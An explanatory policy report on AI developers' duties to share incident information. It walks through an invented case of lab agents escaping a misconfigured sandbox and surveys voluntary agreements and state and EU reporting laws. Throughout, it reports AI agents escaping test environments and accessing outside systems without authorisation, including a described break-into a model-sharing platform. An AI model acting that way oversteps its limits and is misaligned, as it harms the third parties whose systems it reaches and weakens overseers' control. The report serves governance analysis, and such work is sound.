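# Duties on AI developers to share incident information, and whether compliance can be verified

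## What is a duty to share incident information?

A duty to share incident information requires an AI developer to tell an outside party when one of its systems causes harm or acts outside the developer's control. The recipient may be a government office, a competitor, the victim, or a body that gathers reports for a whole industry. Aviation, nuclear power and health care have long had such reporting systems, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine such industries for lessons. AI developers' duties are new and patchy. California, New York and Illinois require the developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to report "critical safety incidents", according to the legal research group LawAI. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and developers have also made some voluntary promises.

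The subject drew wide attention in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the agents, which are AI models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, could conduct cyberattacks. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but the research centre GovAI points out in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the public learned of this and other recent incidents only from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators.

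### An invented case

Laboratory A tests its agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep their actions away from the rest of the internet. A and its rivals B and C all use the same popular free sandbox software, which A did not write. One Thursday an engineer at A, reading old logs, finds that several agents got out the previous weekend through a badly configured connection and sent requests to outside computers. As far as she can tell, they damaged nothing. She closes the gap in an afternoon, but it remains open at B and C.

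Whom should A tell, and how soon? And if A tells nobody, how would anyone find out?

A real developer in A's position in December 2026 would be dealing with some of these organisations:

- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (now part of SpaceX) are large American AI companies, and so the likeliest B and C.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* recounts. Its members exchange safety information through it.
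- The California Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.
- The European AI Office receives serious-incident reports from the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and can act on them.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models which developers choose to submit.
- METR is an independent evaluator that tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers.
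- The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a proposed clearinghouse, a body that would take in reports from many parties and pass on what others need. An alliance of more than 120 technology organisations published the plan in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its developer's control or authorisation. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both: A's escape is an incident because nobody authorised the agents to leave, and a near miss because it caused no harm.

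Definitions of "incident" in law and policy are often narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones and finds that the OECD and the EU AI Act count only harm that has already happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection, also counts near harm.

Wei and Heim distinguish incidents, which are events, from "issues" or flaws, which are conditions that make an incident possible. By their definitions, A has had an incident, while B and C have only an issue, a hole in the sandbox that no agent has yet used. If A's engineer had spotted the hole by reading the configuration file before any agent went through it, A would have had only an issue too. A duty that covered only incidents would not have required her to report it, although B and C would have needed the warning just as much.

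### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes the three terms in its title along four dimensions. People in the field often use these terms interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
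| Direction | Among many parties | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

The Frontier Model Forum uses "information sharing" broadly, to include, for instance, a developer informally briefing a government agency on a new threat. Peer sharing is the part of information sharing in which one developer gives incident information to another, directly or through a shared body. Regulator reporting means notifying a government body of an incident. A's engineer closing the gap is therefore incident response, while a notice to California's state government would be regulator reporting and a call to B would be peer sharing. These channels do not substitute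 for one another. The Forum stated in slides for a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

B and C need a notice that is triggered by a particular event and has a deadline, as in incident reporting, but that goes to competitors. None of the three columns quite describes this. The Forum places near misses and other early warnings mostly in voluntary sharing. It argues that overly broad mandatory triggers would make serious reports hard to spot and discourage companies from volunteering other information. The concern about volume is reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies that a broader trigger would bind. The definitions do not rule out an event-triggered duty between peers, and the draft principles for SAFE include timely notice to affected organisations.

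### Telling and talking, binding and voluntary

A notification duty obliges a party to tell named recipients that a defined event has happened. A consultation clause obliges the parties to discuss a concern, usually when one of them asks, but does not oblige them to agree. A notification duty would require A to tell B about the hole without being asked, whereas a typical consultation clause would let A wait until B asks, and B has no reason to ask about a hole it has not noticed.

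The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is closer to consultation. Its signatories "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. A could raise its escape at such a meeting, but this promise does not require it to.

An undertaking to share incident information can be binding or voluntary. States can bind themselves by treaty to consult, and companies can volunteer to notify. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that the Accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. In early December, its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers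 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In November, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed a text in Paris backing better incident reporting. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. SB 53, by contrast, is law. According to METR's summary, a developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

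### The parts of a duty

A duty that could settle A's case needs eight parts: someone who owes it, a trigger, a deadline, required content, a recipient, a permitted use for the information, a consequence for breach, and a means of checking. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) treat a reporting duty as a chain of four of these (recipient, trigger, deadline and consequence) and argue that nobody can enforce it in practice if one is missing. They found 27 working provisions on serious-incident reporting in jurisdictions outside the United States and China, including the EU, but only three stated both a deadline and a consequence.

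A most obviously owes the duty, since its agents got out. But the cloud company that hosts A's tests, or an outside evaluator running the test for A, might see the odd traffic first. In the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected, each actor has to report only on what is within its own control, so a bystander who notices A's problem has no duty to report it.

The reporting period can start when an incident happens or when the developer discovers it. A's agents escaped at the weekend and the engineer found out on Thursday, so a period that started with the escape would already have been running for days. Starting it at discovery is fairer to A, but it also favours a laboratory that never reads its logs. Exemptions also affect what gets reported. Wei and Heim cite research finding that, under American data-breach laws that exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in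 which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Similarly, a rule that exempted "harmless" escapes would give A a reason to classify its own escape as harmless.

Many rules set no deadline beyond "promptly" or "without undue delay". Schwab and colleagues object that without a stated period, there is no point at which a developer breaches the duty. The Forum warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the developer has already found the root cause. Wei and Heim suggest phased reports for severe incidents, with a first notice soon after discovery and the details later. This would suit A, which could send two lines on Thursday evening naming the package and the setting to change, then a full account the following month. B's agents are already running, so B would need the first notice much sooner than fifteen days.

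B and C need to know the software version, the faulty setting, the agents' route out and the traces they left in the logs, but not how A built its model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of split, in which an incident report describes the hazardous use but leaves out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data. Even with this split, a description detailed enough for B to close the hole may be detailed enough for an attacker to exploit it.

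Choosing the recipients is difficult because A may not know who else uses the package. Besides B and C, they could include the volunteers who maintain it, the owners of the outside computers, and perhaps a regulator. A clearinghouse could pass the warning on, and could also notice if B and C had each seen a little strange traffic and dismissed it. Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for reading different developers' reports together. Kolt and colleagues would share only with developers that contribute information themselves. That gives companies a reason to join, but a small laboratory outside the scheme would not get the warning and would remain vulnerable.

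Permitted use is what B may do with the information. The Forum's sharing agreement limits recipients to listed safety and security purposes, so a member in B's position could fix its sandbox but could not tell A's customers that A is careless. If the recipient is a regulator, A will want to know whether its report can be used as evidence against it. A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects those who share from some liability or penalty, settles this in advance.

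Breaching a duty can have consequences other than a fine. For voluntary schemes, Kolt and colleagues suggest something like a bond. Developers would pay in before joining and get the money back in stages as they take part in good faith. Of the 27 provisions in the Schwab survey, 19 stated no consequence for breach. In India, at least, this was partly deliberate, since the government's guidelines keep penalties out of a planned incident database to encourage people to report to it.

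The means of checking compliance is the part that drafters most easily leave out, and it is not among the four links in Schwab and colleagues' chain. One partial substitute is a public record of the reports received. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries' arrangements on whether a reporting channel and a legal obligation exist and, separately, on whether officials have published records of handling specific incidents since 2024. Such records show that the channel is used, but they can't show that A should have reported its escape, because the proof is in the weekend's logs, which A holds.

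### Why a missing report is harder to check than a false one

A developer's reports are accurate if they are true, and complete if they cover every event the developer should have reported. Kolt and colleagues group "inaccurate or incomplete" information as misreporting, but checking accuracy is very different from checking completeness.

An investigator can check a report's accuracy by starting from its claims. If A writes that several agents left on Saturday through a certain connection, she can compare this with the logs, question the engineer and run the test again. To check completeness, she would have to find events that A didn't report, and the reports give her no starting point. Suppose a regulator receives 12 accurate reports from A in a year. A's completeness is 12/N, where N is the number of events that met the trigger for reporting. A has complied perfectly if N is 12, but has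 hidden or overlooked nine events in ten if N is 120. The regulator's file is identical in both cases, so the regulator can't work out N from it. An empty file is just as ambiguous, since A may have had no reportable events or may have failed to report them.

N may be unclear even inside the company. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, which relays a report by Axios. Some came from exercises in which testers deliberately tried to make the models misbehave, and many of the incidents would probably not meet any legal definition. Whoever sorts them effectively sets N, and at present that is mostly the developer.

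An incident may go unreported because nobody noticed it or because nobody disclosed it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) says that soon after the Hugging Face break-in, AI companies found comparable cases elsewhere that had gone unnoticed or undisclosed. Undiscovered incidents call for better monitoring and undisclosed ones for stronger incentives to report, but outsiders can't tell the two apart. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's own review after the break-in found three occasions on which Claude models had reached the open internet from misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Before that review, a statement from Anthropic that it had nothing to report could have been honest.

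Victims can't be relied on to reveal incidents that developers don't report, since some of the organisations that AI agents targeted in the summer of 2026 never noticed, according to PYMNTS. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) uses the term "detection asymmetry" for the underlying problem, which is that the early signs of most types of incident are visible almost only to developers, who have the least institutional incentive to report them. The paper treats this as a reason to make reporting mandatory. A mandate would give A a reason to speak, but it would not let anyone else see the logs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also cites evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting in other fields, such as the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. To check whether A had stayed silent about an incident, an outsider would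 need a record of that weekend that A neither wrote nor could edit, such as the cloud company's network logs.

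## What have AI developers agreed to tell one another?

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public evidence that any AI developer has a binding, enforceable duty to report incidents to another. The largest American developers have one working arrangement for sharing information with one another, and it is voluntary. They have also signed or discussed several wider safety commitments, some of which are closely related to incident sharing. If laboratory A in the invented case were a real company, it would find a good deal of encouragement to warn B and C, but there is no known promise that B or C could enforce if A said nothing.

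### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The working arrangement is an agreement that the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, deliberately narrow and open only to members. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-member frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. If A and B were members and C was not, A could use this channel to warn B but not C.

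The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling what the firms could share and what legal protection they needed. Meanwhile, the Forum tried something simpler. It helped notify researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on malicious actors. Both companies were publishing this material anyway, and asking a company to share an embarrassing accident that nobody else knows about is harder.

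What members share must fall into one of three categories:

| Category | What it covers | The Forum's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Flaws that may compromise the safety, security or intended working of frontier models | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, data poisoning (tampering with training data) |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them | Possible attackers, their routes of attack, technical signs of an attack |
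| Capabilities of concern | Abilities of frontier models that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; model autonomy |

The Frontier Model Forum also lists nine purposes for which a member may use the information it receives: detecting threats, developing models safely, planning for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal safety guidance, monitoring for abnormal behaviour, and finding and fixing weaknesses in its own systems. Under these terms, a member would not be allowed to use a rival's account of a dangerous capability to build a better product.

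The Forum's public documents are most exact about permitted use. Its announcement, progress update and issue brief mention no event that obliges a member to share, no deadline, no penalty for holding something back, and no way for the Forum or other members to find out. The lack of a trigger looks deliberate, because the issue brief treats information sharing as an exchange that depends on trust and quickly loses value if participants fear penalties or legal liability. That is a sensible basis for trading jailbreaks, where every member has something to offer and to gain. It does less for A's engineer on Thursday evening, who has bad news about her own company and nothing to gain by sharing it.

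Parts of the agreement may still bind the members as a contract. The Forum says it built a legal framework that protects intellectual property and keeps the sharing within antitrust law, and the limits on using shared information would have little effect if recipients could ignore them. But such terms cover how members use a warning they receive, and don't require anyone to send one.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, states that members had successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also drew on the agreement to develop resources on "dual-use" prompts, including datasets for testing how models respond to them. These prompts are questions, on subjects such as biology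 or computer security, that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. In May the Forum added that the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member firms.

Outsiders can't check any of this. The Forum's updates include no count of what members shared, no example of a fix and no breakdown by company, so readers can't tell how much the six firms exchanged or whether two of them supplied nearly all of it. Outsiders also can't estimate how much the members withheld. Some of the secrecy is justified, because attackers could use a collection of working jailbreaks. But publishing the number of items shared in each category each quarter would help attackers very little, and it would at least show whether members were using the channel.

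### Would the agreement cover an escape?

A's escape probably does not fit any of the three categories. The Forum defines "vulnerabilities" as flaws that affect frontier models, and its examples are all ways of attacking a model or bypassing its safeguards. The flaw at A is in ordinary sandbox software, which A did not write. "Threats" covers outsiders who try to get at a model, but in A's case the model's agents got out and reached other people's computers.

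"Capabilities of concern" is more promising, because its examples include cyberattacks and model autonomy. If A's agents had broken out of a sound sandbox by a new method, the incident would clearly belong here, because A would have learned something about what its model can do. But the agents went through a badly configured connection. B needs to know which setting to change, and a report on the model's capabilities might leave that out.

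On a generous reading, the agreement would cover the warning. The Forum lists its examples only as things each category "may include", and a hole in the sandbox arguably compromises the safety of the model inside it. The agreement would also permit B to use the warning to fix its own sandbox. So A could probably warn B under the agreement, but is not clearly expected to.

The omission of containment failures is awkward because escapes from tests have turned out to be common. Infosecurity Magazine reports that by the time of the White House Accord in September 2026, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environments. All three companies are parties to the Forum agreement, but it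 is not public whether any of them warned the others through it. The Forum drew up its categories in March 2025, well before these disclosures, and repeated them almost unchanged in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. It has said it will refine the arrangement over time, and adding containment failures to the list would be an obvious change.

### The White House Accord

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, OpenAI's president and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Four of the six companies are also parties to the Forum agreement. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the Accord. The document runs to two pages, one of them signatures, and asks each company for four layers of control:

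1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of the company's models (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. They should also ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
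4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The internal controls are meant to prevent events like A's escape. If A had signed the Accord and followed it, the engineer's discovery should reach the internal team and, if it was serious enough, the board committee, but it would go no further. The passages that Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quote cover all four layers and contain no duty to share an incident with another company. Every report they require stays within the company and its auditors. The Accord's opening sentence likewise makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely".

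The promise of regular meetings is the only part of the Accord that involves the other signatories. They could adopt a rule on sharing incidents at a meeting, but a meeting some weeks away won't help B if its agents are running tonight.

The Accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies have to police themselves. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that the companies had already promised some of the measures or were taking them in some form. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told AP he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, and pointed to the recent hacking incidents.

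When the signatories met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, they set dates for the internal controls as well as for the external auditor and the board review. Reuters, citing a White House statement, reports that each company is to form its internal team and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place by 31 December 2026, and that the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The dates make the Accord easier to monitor, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But these commitments all concern how a company monitors itself, and the dates don't require one company to tell another anything more.

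The task force took a firmer line in comments to Axios, saying that reporting and fixing incidents is a national security duty and not voluntary, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the story through Anadolu Agency. The article does not describe how compliance would be monitored or any penalty for failing to comply, and it does not mention warning other developers.

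### The Paris Call

The declaration that companies and governments signed in Paris in November comes closer to a promise to warn. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the firms committed to allowing some independent testing, providing early warnings, and shutting systems down when things go wrong. The stated aims include collective responses to emerging threats. Unlike the Accord, the version published by the Dutch government, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), starts from the premise that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of these risks alone. That premise is a much better argument for telling B about the sandbox.

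An early warning would be the right thing for A to send. BetaKit does not say who would receive such warnings, what would trigger them or how soon they would be due. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Coverage is also incomplete. BetaKit counts ten companies and six governments as signatories, while Libnanews counted seven companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have signed, but BetaKit lists Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments among those that have not. The declaration remains open to new signatories.

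More recently, on 4 December, King Charles unveiled ten principles for human-centred AI with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system. One principle is that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, which is too general to settle whether one developer should tell another about an incident.

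### The planned Standards Authority, and Meta's objection

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might write rules on incident reporting. The idea gained momentum with a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). Hassabis proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early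 in 2027. The body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had not announced a launch by 5 December.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The White House then told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government got further involved.

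As 李 describes the plan, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors, and set norms for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also spell out how laboratories should carry out safety promises they have already made. Who would receive the incident reports is unclear. If the norms only standardised what developers send to governments, B and C would be no better off. The work on existing promises could matter more for sharing between developers, because the Forum agreement is one of those promises. The Authority could set the trigger and deadline for sharing, which the Forum has never published.

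It is unclear whether the body could make anyone comply, since, as Stan notes, nobody has set out its enforcement powers. FINRA can discipline brokers largely because American law requires most of them to belong to it. A body that three companies set up on their own would have only the powers its members gave it, and a member that disliked a ruling could presumably leave. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted the whole idea, remarking that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

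Meta is the main holdout among the large American developers. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against a standards body, according to Gold. On 15 September he argued publicly that every laboratory already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, since it would face significant liability for harm and would lose ground to rivals if it neglected alignment. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that he gave Meta as an example, saying it had delayed its Muse agent to strengthen security and already used independent evaluators in several areas, and that other laboratories could "just do this too". He was responding to calls for a joint slowdown, which also raise antitrust problems, and did not directly address incident sharing.

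When applied to incidents, the argument holds only for a developer's own systems. A's engineer closed the gap in an afternoon, much as Zuckerberg would predict. But A's liability for its own agents and its wish to keep its own customers give it little reason to get the same gap closed at B.

Meta does accept some common arrangements. It is a party to the Forum agreement, and two weeks after his post Zuckerberg signed the Accord, which he called a significant positive step. The Accord fits his position fairly well because most of it is about each company looking after its own models, though it also commits Meta to meeting the others about standards. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the Authority's first round of evaluations, though its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. So even if the Authority wrote a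 good rule on warning other developers, the rule might not at first apply to a company that has already disclosed a testing incident of its own.

### The cross-testing talks

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a different kind of arrangement, in which each would look for dangers in the other's models. They had done this once before. In the summer of 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), each company ran safety evaluations on the other's publicly available models, including tests for misalignment and made-up facts. Both companies then wrote about the exercise on their blogs.

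Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic negotiated a legally binding contract to test each other's AI models again. The Information broke the story on 21 September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, relays the terms. Each company would get access to the other's commercially available models through the programming interface that customers use, and would not keep the other's data. One person familiar with the talks said it was unclear whether the companies had concluded the deal before OpenAI's agents carried out the July attacks. Both companies declined to comment.

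Ehsan (2026) goes further in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, saying that the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. That claim comes from a summary of other reporting on The AI Daily Brief, so it deserves less weight than the original account, which left the outcome open. The idea still has some support. Elon Musk proposed in September that laboratories review each other's models before release, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has backed a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to place independent safety evaluators inside each company.

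Even if signed, the contract would not have created a duty to share incidents, though it would have been notable as a binding safety agreement between two direct rivals. In cross-testing, an outsider finds a flaw and tells the model's owner, whereas A's case needs the owner to tell outsiders. The terms also covered only commercially available models, and the agents in the July break-in ran on an unreleased one. B could test A's public model every day through the customer interface and never learn that agents had escaped A's sandbox over a weekend.

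## What must developers tell governments, and does it reach other developers?

Governments ask more of AI developers than the developers have asked of one another. Several laws require developers to report their own incidents by a fixed deadline and set fines if they don't. But the reports go to government offices, and neither of the two main regimes in force in December 2026 requires those offices to warn other developers. So Laboratory A could obey every law that applied to it, and B and C might still hear nothing about the hole in their sandboxes.

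Those two regimes are California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. New York's law starts on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's starts either that day or a year later. Four bills in Congress would add federal reporting systems, but none had become law by 5 December 2026.

| Regime | Status | Recipient | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Who else may learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
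| California, SB 53 | In force | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies; anonymised yearly summary |
| EU, general-purpose models | In force | European AI Office, sometimes national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code of Practice | Fines by the European Commission | Confidential; no duty to warn developers |
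| EU, high-risk systems | Largely postponed to 2027 or 2028 | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Set in national law | European Commission |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, by one news report | No known duty to warn developers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 2027 or 2028 | Emergency agency and Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $3 million per violation, by one news report | No known duty to warn developers |
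| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Commerce Department | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation per day | State attorneys general who opt in; anonymised yearly summary |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | House bill | Commerce Secretary | 7 days, less if danger is imminent | $2 million per violation per day | Congressional leaders, other agencies |
| Secure AI Development Act | Senate bill | NIST | None (voluntary) | None | The public, through a database |
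| S. 5601 | Senate bill | Defense Department | 72 hours | None described | Two congressional committees |

### California

SB 53's reporting duty applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with a very large amount of computing power. They must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

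Developers and members of the public can both file reports with the Office through a secure online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The owner of an outside computer that A's agents contacted could therefore file a report. The Office must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public.

A developer's report can be very short. Under the statute, as published on Counsel Stack, it must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. It does not have to include the cause, the software involved or the fix. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to. This light burden is sensible for a first notice, but it means the Office may never receive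 the detail that another laboratory would need.

The Office or the state Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The list does not include other developers or foreign governments, so the statute gives the Office no express power to send A's report to B or to the European AI Office. Before forwarding a report, officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so B could not use that law to get one.

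Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This report is the only routine output of the system from which other developers might learn anything, and it must leave out whatever would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

These choices make more sense given the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. Lawmakers and agencies are the right recipients for that evidence, but not for information needed to close a hole at B before its next test. The report also treats how to sort incident information as a choice California is still making, and says the state will need to ensure that developers report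 enough about serious incidents. The statute leaves some room for this because its four items are a minimum for the reporting form. The Office could add questions about the cause and about whether other developers might have the same problem, although it is less clear that a developer would have to answer them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Developers will report to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law and can write detailed rules. According to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California*, the duty to report covers all frontier developers, but the enforcement powers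 it describes apply to large ones. *New York governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, a news report from before the final amendments, puts the fine for failing to submit reports or making false statements at up to $1 million.

Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that under the state's law, SB 315, the period begins when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. That is probably earlier than California's starting point, since a developer could reasonably believe that its agents had escaped before it had confirmed how. The developer must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert law enforcement or a public safety authority within 24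 hours. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes SB315 Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits for Frontier AI*.

Law firms give different start dates for the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says it takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the core duties, including incident reporting, start on 1 January 2028. Both may be right if the Act takes effect a year before its main duties. This would be consistent with a Particle News report that legislators delayed full implementation into 2028. Until the state clarifies the dates, a cautious developer would prepare for the earlier one.

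A's engineer found the escape on a Thursday, so under a 72-hour deadline A would have to tell state officials by Sunday, 12 days sooner than under California's deadline. The earlier report would not help B, because these law firms mention no duty on either state to pass the news to other developers. New York's new office could in principle use its rule-making power to ask for more technical detail, but any power to send that detail to a competitor would have to come from the Act.

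### The European Union

The EU has two reporting duties, one for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most advanced ones, and one for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The first matters more for A. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

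The Act does not turn that phrase into a number of days for these models. The EU's Code of Practice does. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the Act, and the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter* gives its deadlines for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
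- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Each period begins when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. A developer that has not signed the Code must still comply with Article 55, but has to work out for itself what "undue delay" means.

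The Code requires far more information than California does. The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the developer's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must add a root cause analysis and any related patterns the developer found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses. The signatories recognise that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which removes one reason to delay.

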